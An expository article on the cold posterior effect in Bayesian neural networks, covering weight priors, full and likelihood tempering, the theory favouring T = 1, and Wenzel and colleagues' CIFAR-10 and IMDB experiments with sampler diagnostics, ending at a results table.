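# Weight priors and posterior temperature in Bayesian deep learning

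## Networks with a probability distribution over their weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fitted value for each, and its predictions are averages over that distribution. Bayes' rule specifies how the training data should change the distribution, and when its assumptions hold, no other rule predicts better on average. Yet in many experiments the predictions improve when researchers make the distribution narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes.

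Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, gave the name "cold posterior effect" to the finding that Bayesian neural networks often predict better when the posterior's temperature T is below 1. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1, and lowering T tightens the distribution around the best-fitting weights. Much of the field works on computing the Bayesian answer more accurately, and they worried that this effort has little point if the accurate answer predicts badly. The puzzle is still open. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, found the effect pronounced under some approximation methods and weak under others.

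### Prior, likelihood, posterior

A neural network passes an input $x$, such as an image, through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Write $w$ for the full list of its $d$ weights. In a classifier the last layer converts the result into one probability per class, so each setting of $w$ defines a distribution $p(y \mid x, w)$ over the label $y$. For a training set $\mathcal{D}$ of $n$ labelled examples, the likelihood is the probability that a given $w$ assigns to all the observed labels together:

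$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

The weight prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over weights before anyone looks at the labels. The usual choice is the isotropic Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$, under which every weight is independently normal with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. The result is the posterior:

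$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w')\, p(w')\, dw'}.$$

To predict the label of a new input, one averages the network's predictions over the posterior. This average is the posterior predictive:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

Suppose only two weight settings are possible. One has posterior probability 0.6 and gives a 90% chance that an image shows a cat; the other has posterior probability 0.4 and gives a 20% chance. The posterior predictive probability of a cat is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, or 62%, whereas using only the more probable setting would give 90%.

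### Weight decay is the same prior without the averaging

Ordinary training looks for a single good weight setting. If the target of the search is the setting with the highest posterior density, the result is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the denominator of Bayes' rule drops out because it does not depend on $w$. With a Gaussian prior this leaves

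$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_w \left[ -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j^2 \right].$$

The first term is the standard cross-entropy loss for classifiers. The second is a penalty on large weights, which comes from the exponent of the Gaussian density. Training software normally divides everything by $n$, which gives the average loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ with $\lambda = 1/(n\sigma^2)$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on that penalty multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, hence the name weight decay. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) note in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that, in the same way, a Laplace prior becomes a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, and a flat prior leaves plain maximum likelihood.

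CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so by this conversion a prior with $\sigma = 1$ corresponds to $\lambda = 0.00002$. Wenzel and colleagues used that prior for their Bayesian image classifier but trained the conventional baseline with a penalty coefficient of 0.002, at least a hundred times stronger. Their comparison therefore changes both the prior and the procedure, although in a separate experiment on training-set size they ran both procedures on the same posterior.

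Conventional training and averaging over the posterior can give quite different predictions, even with identical priors. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) argues that this averaging, rather than the prior or Bayes' rule, distinguishes a Bayesian method. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) treat conventional training as a crude Bayesian approximation that puts all the posterior probability on one point. The approximation is accurate if the posterior has one narrow peak and the network's predictions barely change across it, but poor if the posterior is broad and different weights in it give different predictions.

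There is also a geometric reason, which becomes stronger as the number of weights grows. The point of highest density can be far from most of the probability. For a million independent weights with unit variance, the joint density is highest at zero, yet practically every draw is a vector of length close to 1,000. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas averaging over the same prior involves vectors of about that length.

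### Too many weights, and two kinds of uncertainty

In classical statistics, with few parameters and many observations, the posterior shrinks towards the true parameter values as data accumulate, so averaging over it soon gives almost the same result as optimising. Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples, often far more. Many weight settings then fit the training labels about equally well, and some of them disagree on new inputs. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the classical argument does not apply to such networks. Wilson and Izmailov argue that a Bayesian average should help most in this situation, because it combines many good solutions that make different mistakes.

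Epistemic uncertainty is disagreement among plausible weight settings, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the labels themselves, for example when a blurred digit could be a 1 or a 7, and it remains no matter how many examples one collects. The posterior predictive combines the two into a single number, so a prediction of 50% can mean that every plausible weight setting gives 50%, or that half of them give 99% and the other half 1%.

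### Why T = 1 should win

The claim that Bayes' rule predicts best has a short proof. Suppose the true weights $w^*$ are drawn from the prior, and all training and test labels are drawn from $p(y \mid x, w^*)$. Let $q(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$ be any rule that turns training data $\mathcal{D}$ and a new input $x$ into class probabilities. We score it by log loss, $-\log q(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$, which is large when the rule gives the true label $y$ a low probability.

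Now hold the training data and the new input fixed. Given those data, $w^*$ has the distribution $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$, so the new label has the distribution $p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$, the posterior predictive. The expected loss of the rule $q$ is therefore

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \log q(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the posterior predictive, which does not depend on $q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ measures how far $q$ departs from $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. So $q = p$ is the best choice for every dataset, and therefore on average over datasets. This result covers predictions from a cooled posterior and from the MAP estimate, since each is a choice of $q$. George, Liang and Xu (2006), in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler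 loss*, credit the result to Aitchison. *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) gives the corollary that, under a given prior, plugging any single estimate into the model predicts worse than the Bayesian average.

A one-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. An unknown mean $\mu$ produces one observation $x$ with noise of variance 1, and the task is to predict a second observation with the same noise. Under a flat prior the posterior for $\mu$ is normal around $x$ with variance 1. Cooling, which raises the posterior to the power $1/T$, changes that variance to $T$, and the prediction is then normal around $x$ with variance $1 + T$. Compared with a forecaster who knows $\mu$, the expected extra log loss is

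$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log(1+T) + \frac{2}{1+T} - 1\right].$$

This comes to 0.500 at T = 0 (plugging in $x$ as if it were the mean), 0.369 at T = 0.5, 0.347 at T = 1 and 0.383 at T = 2. The minimum at T = 1 is shallow, so moderate cooling raises the value only slightly.

The theorem concerns an average over many true parameters drawn from the prior. For one fixed true parameter, the best predictor depends on that parameter, as Bolik and Hofmann (2024) point out in *Optimality of Right-Invariant Priors*. The benchmark CIFAR-10 is a single dataset, not an average over draws from a prior, so a temperature below 1 could perform best there without contradicting the theorem. However, the effect is hard to dismiss as chance because it recurs across datasets and architectures.

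Wenzel and colleagues also checked the theorem in a setting where its assumptions hold by construction. They generated synthetic data from the prior and likelihood of small networks with one to three layers of ten hidden units. They then sampled the posterior at a range of temperatures and found that predictions were best at T = 1.

### Three ways the guarantee can fail

The proof assumes that $p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$ is the actual distribution of the new label given the data, and three kinds of error can make this assumption false.

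- The prior may be wrong. Nobody thinks that the labels of photographs came from a network with random Gaussian weights; researchers use that prior largely for convenience.
- The likelihood may be wrong, for instance because annotators discarded the ambiguous images, or because training adds altered copies of each image as if they were fresh data.
- The computation may be inexact. The integral over the posterior has no closed form for a neural network, so every reported "Bayesian" prediction is an approximation.

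None of these errors necessarily favours a cold posterior. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the analyst takes the variance of the first observation to be 2 when it is really 1. The posterior variance is then twice what it should be, and the best temperature is 0.5. If the analyst assumes a variance of 0.5 instead, the best temperature is 2. The best temperature is also 0.5 when the model is correct but the algorithm returns a posterior variance of 2 where the exact answer is 1, so we cannot identify the cause from the best temperature alone. Before the cold posterior effect drew attention, statisticians who worried about wrong models mostly studied temperatures above 1, which slow the posterior's concentration.

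### Approximating the average

Most methods replace the integral with an average over $S$ weight settings, $\frac{1}{S}\sum_s p(y \mid x, w^{(s)})$, and differ in how they obtain those settings.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle moving over the posterior surface, using gradients computed on the full training set, and its samples converge to the exact posterior. HMC needs a lot of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) spread the work over 512 specialised processors, and one sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the data.

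Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SG-MCMC) estimates gradients from small batches of data and adds random noise. The small batches keep the computation low enough for ordinary use. The method is biased because the batches introduce their own noise and the usual versions omit the accept-or-reject step that would correct simulation errors.

Variational inference approximates the posterior with the member of a simple family of distributions that is closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The mean-field version (MFVI) treats all weights as independent, so it cannot represent a posterior in which a change in one weight compensates for a change in another.

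The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate, with a spread set by the curvature of the log posterior there. It describes the posterior around that one solution and misses any others.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of a network, each trained from a different random starting point. Its inventors presented it as a non-Bayesian method, but Wilson and Izmailov argue that it approximates the Bayesian average well because separate training runs reach solutions that make different predictions.

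### Scores for predictions

Experiments on temperature report up to four scores on held-out data, and the preferred temperature can depend on the score.

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the true class gets the highest predicted probability. A correct prediction counts the same whether that probability is 51% or 99%.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL), which some papers call test cross-entropy, is the negative natural log of the probability the model gives to the true label, averaged over the test set. Lower is better. A probability of 0.9 on the true label gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can make up most of the average.

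The Brier score is the squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and the vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, averaged over the test set. It also rewards accurate probabilities, but its penalty for each mistake is bounded. Cheng and colleagues report its square root.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. One sorts the predictions into bins by the probability of the top class, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the sizes of these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If a network is right on 80 of the 100 images to which it gave about 95%, the gap for that bin is about 0.15. A low ECE does not make a predictor useful, since always giving 10% to each of ten equally common classes is perfectly calibrated but no better than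 guessing.

The argument for T = 1 under log loss also applies to the Brier score and accuracy. If the model is correct, the posterior predictive also minimises the expected Brier score, and its most probable class is the guess most likely to be right. Accuracy is less sensitive to temperature, however, because any temperature that gives the same top class as T = 1 on every input has the same accuracy.

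## What posterior temperature changes

The word "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where a system at temperature $T$ occupies a state of energy $U$ with probability proportional to $e^{-U/T}$. For a Bayesian neural network, the energy of a weight setting is its negative log posterior density, without the normalising constant:

$$U(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) - \log p(w).$$

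At $T = 1$, $e^{-U(w)}$ is the likelihood times the prior, as in Bayes' rule. The cold posterior of Wenzel and colleagues uses a lower $T$:

$$p_{\text{cold}}(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto e^{-U(w)/T} = \left[\,p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\,\right]^{1/T}.$$

If one weight setting has twice the density of another at $T = 1$, it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the density at $T = 0.1$, but only 1.41 times at $T = 2$. The ranking of weight settings by density is the same at every temperature.

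A likelihood-tempered posterior leaves the prior as it was:

$$p_{\text{temp}}(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)^{1/T}\, p(w).$$

At $T = 0.1$, the tempered posterior is exactly the Bayes posterior for a dataset that contains every training example ten times. A cold posterior at the same temperature counts both the data and the prior ten times.

The names vary between papers. Wenzel and colleagues use the terms "full" and "partial" tempering, while Cheng and colleagues call the version that changes only the likelihood "posterior tempering". Wilson and Izmailov use "cold posterior" for that version too, so the two sides of the dispute described below do not always mean the same distribution by that term.

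### A Gaussian prior absorbs the difference

Let $s^2$ be the prior variance of a weight, and keep $\sigma^2$ for observation noise. The prior density is proportional to $e^{-w^2/2s^2}$, and raising it to the power $1/T$ gives

$$\left(e^{-w^2/2s^2}\right)^{1/T} = e^{-w^2/(2Ts^2)},$$

which is the density of $\mathcal{N}(0, Ts^2)$ up to a constant. A cold posterior with prior variance $s^2$ is therefore the same distribution as a likelihood-tempered posterior with prior variance $Ts^2$, as Aitchison (2020) points out in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers who retune the prior variance at each temperature search the same set of posteriors under either definition. If they hold the variance fixed, the definitions can give very different results. Under an $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior at $T = 0.01$, the cold posterior has an effective prior standard deviation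 of 0.1, against 1 for the likelihood-tempered one.

Dividing the posterior energy $U$ by $T$ does not move its minimum, so a cold posterior has the same MAP estimate at every temperature. Tempering only the likelihood does change the MAP estimate, because it multiplies the equivalent weight-decay coefficient by $T$, which allows larger weights when $T<1$.

Some other priors change shape when cooled. The Cauchy density is proportional to $1/(1+w^2)$, and at $T = 0.5$ it becomes proportional to $1/(1+w^2)^2$, whose tails fall off much faster. Cheng and colleagues apply the cold definition to Cauchy and Student-t priors, so lowering the temperature in their experiments also makes the prior's tails lighter. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that a proper prior with bounded density stays proper when cooled,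 meaning that its integral stays finite, so these cooled priors are still usable. Warming can make a proper prior improper. For example, at $T = 2$ the Cauchy density becomes proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+w^2}$, which has an infinite integral.

### A weight on the KL term tempers the likelihood alone

Many papers that use variational inference temper the posterior without mentioning temperature. Suppose we want the distribution $q$ closest to the likelihood-tempered posterior. Writing out the divergence gives

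$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{temp}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)] + \log Z_T,$$

where $p$ is the prior and $Z_T$ is a normalising constant that does not depend on $q$. Multiplying by $T$ and dropping the constant leaves

$$T\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)].$$

At $T = 1$ this is the standard variational objective. Multiplying its KL term by 0.1 to improve predictions therefore tempers the likelihood at $T = 0.1$ and leaves the prior unchanged, as Wenzel and colleagues show in an appendix. Aitchison notes that variational methods usually target tempered posteriors, while work with Langevin samplers typically uses cold ones.

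The same algebra with the cold posterior as the target gives a different objective, $\mathbb{E}_q[U(w)] - T\,H(q)$, where the entropy $H(q)$ measures the spread of $q$. Here $T$ scales only the entropy term, whereas a weight on the KL term scales both the entropy and the log-prior terms. With a Gaussian prior, a KL weight of $T$ still targets the cold posterior if one also changes the prior variance to $Ts^2$.

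### Four observations of one number

Suppose an unknown number has the prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and we observe it four times, each with noise variance 1, and get a mean of 1. In Gaussian models, the precisions (inverse variances) add. The prior contributes 1 and the data contribute 4, so the posterior has variance 1/5 = 0.2 and mean 4/5 = 0.8.

Cooling to $T = 0.1$ multiplies both contributions by ten. The mean stays at 40/50 = 0.8, and the variance becomes 1/50 = 0.02. Tempering only the likelihood leaves the prior's contribution at 1 and raises the data's to 40, which gives a mean of 40/41 (about 0.976) and a variance of 1/41 (about 0.024).

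| Posterior | Mean | Variance | Variance when predicting a fifth observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, T = 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Cold, T = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Likelihood-tempered, T = 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 1.024 |
| Whole posterior warmed, T = 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Likelihood-tempered, T = 10 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 1.714 |

Linear regression follows the same pattern. With inputs $X$ and outputs $y$, the cold posterior has the mean

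$$\left(X^\top X + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{s^2} I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

at every temperature, and its covariance is $T$ times the Bayesian one. Tempering only the likelihood replaces $\sigma^2$ with $T\sigma^2$, so cooling moves the mean towards the least-squares fit. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prefer the cold version for this reason: it can correct the variance of a mean-field approximation without disturbing a mean that is already right.

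In the four-observation example, temperature barely affects the predictions because most of the variance of a fifth observation comes from noise. If the model is correct, the cold posterior adds 0.007 to the expected log loss. The likelihood-tempered posterior adds 0.022, mainly because its mean has moved.

The effect can be larger in a classifier, where confidence depends on how much the sampled networks disagree. Suppose that, under the posterior, the log-odds that an image shows a cat are normal with mean 2 and variance 4. Averaging the probability over this distribution gives 77%. If cooling to $T = 0.1$ reduces the variance to 0.4, the average rises to 87%, close to the 88% that corresponds to log-odds of 2.

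Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) report a much larger change in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with many prior scales and temperatures. At $T = 1$ its confidence was low at every prior scale, whereas some cold posteriors reached 99%. Cooling both sharpens the likelihood and narrows the prior. Since the prior scale had almost no effect, the sharper likelihood is the more probable source of that confidence.

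### How a sampler sets the temperature

Samplers for neural networks rarely compute the power $1/T$. In Langevin dynamics, a particle with position $w$ and momentum $m$ moves over the energy surface according to

$$dw = m\,dt, \qquad dm = -\nabla U(w)\,dt - \gamma m\,dt + \sqrt{2\gamma T}\,dW.$$

The gradient pushes the particle towards low energy, the friction $\gamma$ slows it down, and $dW$ adds random kicks. Stronger kicks let the particle climb further up the energy surface before friction removes the added energy. In the long run, $w$ has a density proportional to $e^{-U(w)/T}$, and $\gamma$ affects only how quickly $w$ reaches this distribution.

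The algorithm takes steps of size $h$ and at each step adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\gamma h T}$ to the momentum. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Wenzel and colleagues, $h\gamma$ is 0.02 at the full step size. Before their layer-by-layer rescaling, the noise therefore has a standard deviation of 0.2 at $T = 1$ and 0.002 at $T = 0.0001$. At $T = 0$, without the rescaling and with a constant step size, the algorithm is stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a standard way to train networks.

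This procedure samples the cold posterior, because the gradient still contains the likelihood and the prior in their original proportions. To temper only the likelihood, one keeps the noise at its $T = 1$ level and multiplies the gradient of the log-likelihood by $1/T$. The chosen $T$ is also only nominal. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that the noise in small-batch gradients raises the effective temperature.

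### Very low and very high temperatures

As $T$ falls to 0, a cold posterior puts all its probability on the weights with the highest posterior density. At $T = 0.01$, a peak whose log density is 1 below the highest has a density $e^{100}$ times smaller. Several weight settings usually tie for the highest density, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections does not change the network's function. These tied settings make identical predictions, so in the exact limit the posterior's prediction is normally that of the MAP estimate.

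Marek and colleagues instead describe the zero-temperature limit as a deep ensemble. This matches how samplers behave in practice. Without noise, each run settles into a nearby peak, so several runs give an average over different peaks, including some with much lower density than the best. A good score at a very low temperature may therefore come from averaging over separate solutions, which the exact cold posterior would do very little of.

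Tempering only the likelihood leads to the maximum-likelihood fit, which is 1 in the four-observation example. When many weight settings fit equally well, the prior still determines how probability is shared among them. For example, if two weights have independent $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ priors and the data constrain only their sum, the likelihood-tempered posterior fixes the sum as $T$ falls to 0 but leaves the difference with its prior variance of 2. In the cold posterior, the difference has variance $2T$, which also falls to 0. If a classifier separates the training classes perfectly, scaling up its last layer always raises the likelihood, so the weights grow without bound as $T$ falls.

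As the temperature $T$ rises, a likelihood-tempered posterior approaches the prior. Tempering the whole posterior also flattens the prior, so the distribution keeps spreading and does not approach any limiting distribution. In the four-observation example, the mean of the fully tempered posterior stays at 0.8 while its variance grows as $0.2T$.

### Softmax temperature is a different setting

Practitioners also use "temperature" for a correction they make to a classifier after training. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns scores (logits) into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number $\tau$, chosen on held-out data, before this step. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, setting $\tau = 0.5$ squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which gives 0.84 and 0.16.

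Temperature scaling doesn't change the weights. For a single network, it never changes which class is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. Posterior temperature changes which weights enter the average and how much their predictions differ, so it can change the predicted class. One can use both, for example by sampling from a cold posterior and then rescaling the averaged probabilities.

### Is a tempered posterior still Bayesian?

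Every posterior here is a valid probability distribution over weights, provided its integral is finite. The dispute is over whether Bayes' rule would give that distribution under some model of how the labels arose.

For regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a likelihood-tempered posterior is the exact posterior of the same model with noise variance $T\sigma^2$, as Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) state in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*. This is because raising the density of $\mathcal{N}(f, \sigma^2)$ to the power $1/T$ gives the density of $\mathcal{N}(f, T\sigma^2)$ times a constant that does not depend on the network's output $f$.

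Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, show the corresponding result for cold posteriors in Gaussian process regression. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal, with covariances that come from a kernel $K$. The predicted mean at a new input $x_*$ is

$$K(x_*, X)\left[K(X,X) + \sigma^2 I\right]^{-1} y.$$

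Multiplying both $K$ and $\sigma^2$ by $T$ leaves the predictive mean unchanged, because the factors cancel, and multiplies the predictive variance by $T$. Inference at temperature $T$ is thus ordinary Bayesian inference with kernel $TK$ and noise variance $T\sigma^2$. Adlam and colleagues compare tuning $T$ to empirical Bayes, the common practice of choosing a prior's settings from the data. They find no such direct equivalence for classification.

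Their equivalence also rescales the noise in the predictions, whereas work on Bayesian neural networks normally leaves that noise unchanged. In the four-observation example at $T = 0.1$, the altered model predicts a fifth observation with variance 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12, while keeping the original noise gives 0.02 + 1 = 1.02. The posterior is the same in both cases, but if the original model is correct, using the smaller variance adds 3.35 to the expected log loss and using the larger adds 0.007.

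Wilson and Izmailov claim more generally that a tempered posterior for one model is always an ordinary posterior for a model with a different likelihood. They define the new likelihood as proportional to $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)^{1/T}$, so that Bayes' rule at $T = 1$ gives the tempered posterior. They acknowledge that the two models can predict differently even though their posteriors are the same.

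Wenzel and colleagues reply that this argument leaves out a normalising factor. A classifier's probabilities must sum to one. If it gives two classes 0.7 and 0.3, tempering at $T = 0.5$ squares these to 0.49 and 0.09, which sum to 0.58. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the sum is 0.98. The sum depends on the weights, so it cannot be dropped as a constant, and dividing by it changes the posterior.

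The rebuttal is correct on this point, and the change matters. Kapoor and colleagues consider a coin with an unknown probability of heads, a uniform prior and one observed head. At $T = 0.1$ the tempered posterior has a mean of 11/12. As $T$ falls, this mean approaches 1, whereas the posterior with the normalised likelihood tends towards a uniform distribution between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. They also tried the normalised likelihood on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a larger relative of ResNet-20. It did not beat the tempered likelihood at any temperature, and the cold posterior effect remained.

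For temperatures below 1, Wenzel and colleagues found that they could make the likelihood valid by giving the missing probability, 0.42 in the first example, to an extra class that never occurs. They rejected this as "entirely non-Bayesian", since the modeller knows that the class cannot occur. Kapoor and colleagues answer that a model may reasonably include a class that is absent from the data. They also suggest interpreting the tempered likelihood as the likelihood of $1/T$ separate observations of the same label.

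When $1/T$ is a whole number, these two readings are compatible. At $T = 0.5$, the model describes two independent labels per image. Both are "cat" with probability 0.49, both are "dog" with probability 0.09, and they differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, which is the missing amount. The extra class then represents disagreement between labellers, which could well occur but would not appear in a dataset that kept only unanimously labelled images, as in Aitchison's model of dataset curation. This reading also justifies predicting a single new label with the original probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. However, it requires each training label to carry the evidence of several independent labels, which copying one label ten times does not provide.

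Marek and colleagues change the prior and keep the ordinary likelihood. Their "confidence prior" multiplies the weight prior by the network's highest class probability on each training image, raised to the power $1/T - 1$. At $T = 0.5$, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, the confidence term and the likelihood each contribute a factor of 0.7, and their product equals the tempered likelihood of 0.49. If the correct class has probability 0.3 and another class has 0.7, the product is 0.21 instead of 0.09, so the prior only approximates tempering where the network is wrong. The prior depends on the training images but not on their labels, and Bayes' rule applies to it unchanged. However, it creates so many local peaks that gradient-based samplers get stuck, and Marek and colleagues still recommend cold posteriors for practical use.

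Other researchers see no need for an equivalent model. Statisticians have long studied tempered likelihoods as generalised Bayesian updating for models known to be wrong. Wilson and Izmailov similarly argue that every neural network model is misspecified, so it would be surprising if $T = 1$ were best. That argument justifies tuning the temperature, but it does not explain why the best value is so often below 1.

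## The experiments that showed cold posteriors predicting better

Researchers had used cold posteriors for years before the effect had a name, some by accident. Wenzel and colleagues list eight earlier papers that did so. Four sampled with SG-MCMC: Li and colleagues (2016), Leimkuhler and colleagues (2019), Heek and Kalchbrenner (2020), and Zhang and colleagues (2020). The other four used variational inference and tempered only the likelihood, by reducing the weight on the KL term: a different Zhang and colleagues (2018), Bae and colleagues (2018), Osawa and colleagues (2019), and Ashukha and colleagues (2020).

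| Paper | Method | Temperature or KL weight |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2016) | SG-MCMC | T = 1/√n |
| Leimkuhler and colleagues (2019) | SG-MCMC | T below 0.001 |
| Heek and Kalchbrenner (2020) | SG-MCMC | T = 1/5 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | SG-MCMC | T = 1/√50,000, about 0.0045 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2018) | Variational | KL weight 1/2 or 1/10 |
| Bae and colleagues (2018) | Variational | KL weight tuned, value not given |
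| Osawa and colleagues (2019) | Variational | KL weight 1/5 or 1/10 |
| Ashukha and colleagues (2020) | Variational | KL weight from 0.00001 to 0.001 |

Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that predicted well at T = 1. The 1/√n in the 2016 paper came from a programming mistake. The original code of Zhang and colleagues (2020) also cooled the posterior unintentionally, which was equivalent to counting every image about 224 times. A revision of that paper added a study of temperature. Such bugs are easy to miss when they improve the results. Heek and Kalchbrenner counted the data about five times to allow for data augmentation, and Osawa and colleagues used a similar factor of five or ten.

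### Two networks and one prior

Wenzel and colleagues then measured the effect directly on two standard tasks. They used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, and a CNN-LSTM on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The CNN-LSTM has a convolutional layer followed by a recurrent layer that reads the review in order. They used 20,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, each cut to at most 100 words. Every weight in both networks had an independent $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior.

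They sampled with a cyclical form of SG-MCMC. Each cycle starts with a large step size, so the sampler moves quickly through weight space. The step size then falls along a cosine curve towards zero, which reduces the simulation error, and one network is saved at the end of the cycle. The ResNet run lasted 1,500 epochs (passes through the training data). They discarded the first 150 and then saved a network every 50, which gave an ensemble of 27. The IMDB run lasted 500 epochs, with 25-epoch cycles starting at epoch 50. The appendix gives an ensemble of seven for this run, although that schedule should produce 18.

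The CIFAR-10 experiment used two practices that do not fit the likelihood in Bayes' rule. It randomly flipped the training images and shifted them by up to four pixels, and its ResNet used batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch. The IMDB experiment used neither practice, and this difference matters for explaining why cold posteriors predicted better.

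For comparison, Wenzel and colleagues trained single networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For CIFAR-10, they followed a public 200-epoch recipe that its developers had tuned for test performance. For IMDB, they minimised the same posterior energy that the sampler used. The IMDB network overfitted after about ten epochs, so they reported its best test score from any epoch, which slightly favours SGD.

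### Twenty-seven samples lost to one network

At T = 1, the ResNet ensemble of 27 posterior samples had an accuracy of 88.2% and a cross-entropy of 0.358. The single SGD network reached 92.22% accuracy, so it made about a third fewer mistakes than the ensemble.

The ensemble did worse than the SGD network at T = 1, but its accuracy and cross-entropy both improved clearly once T was below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, it beat both the SGD network and the T = 1 ensemble. Wenzel and colleagues show the cold results as curves and do not give an exact best value.

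On IMDB the ensemble at T = 1 had an accuracy of 81.95% and a cross-entropy of 0.425, again worse than SGD. The best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. The Brier score and calibration error also improved with cooling on both tasks.

Comparing temperatures is cleaner than comparing a cold ensemble with a single SGD network, because only T changes. When a cold ensemble beats a single SGD network, part of the gain may come from averaging several networks, as in a deep ensemble. Averaging cannot explain the poor result at T = 1, where an ensemble of 27 networks still predicted worse than the single SGD network.

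### Checking the sampler

If the sampler was inaccurate, the poor predictions at T = 1 might not be those of the Bayes posterior. Wenzel and colleagues introduced two diagnostics from molecular simulation to check the sampler's accuracy. Both estimate the temperature the simulation actually reached for each group of weights, such as the weights of one layer.

The kinetic temperature uses the momentum $m$. Let $M$ be the matrix that rescales the dynamics layer by layer, and let $d$ now be the number of weights in the group. Then

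$$\hat{T}_K = \frac{m^\top M^{-1} m}{d}.$$

In an accurate simulation, $m$ is normal with covariance $TM$, so $\hat{T}_K$ is distributed as $T/d$ times a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom. One can therefore compute an interval that should contain $\hat{T}_K$ 99% of the time.

The configurational temperature uses the weights and the energy gradient:

$$\hat{T}_C = \frac{w^\top \nabla U(w)}{d}.$$

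Its average should also be $T$. Integration by parts shows why, since for each weight

$$\int w_j \frac{\partial U}{\partial w_j}\, e^{-U/T}\, dw = T \int e^{-U/T}\, dw.$$

Wenzel and colleagues ran both networks at T = 1 with and without the layer rescaling and the cyclical step size.

| Network | Layer rescaling | Cyclical steps | Kinetic checks passed (ideal 99%) | Configurational temperature (ideal 1) | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
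|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 0.94 | 88.2% | 0.358 |
| ResNet-20 | No | Yes | 97.7% | 1.02 | 88.5% | 0.350 |
| ResNet-20 | Yes | No | 90.5% | 1.23 | 88.0% | 0.381 |
| ResNet-20 | No | No | 67.6% | 1.7 | 86.9% | 0.507 |
| CNN-LSTM | Yes | Yes | 95.4% | 0.99 | 82.0% | 0.425 |
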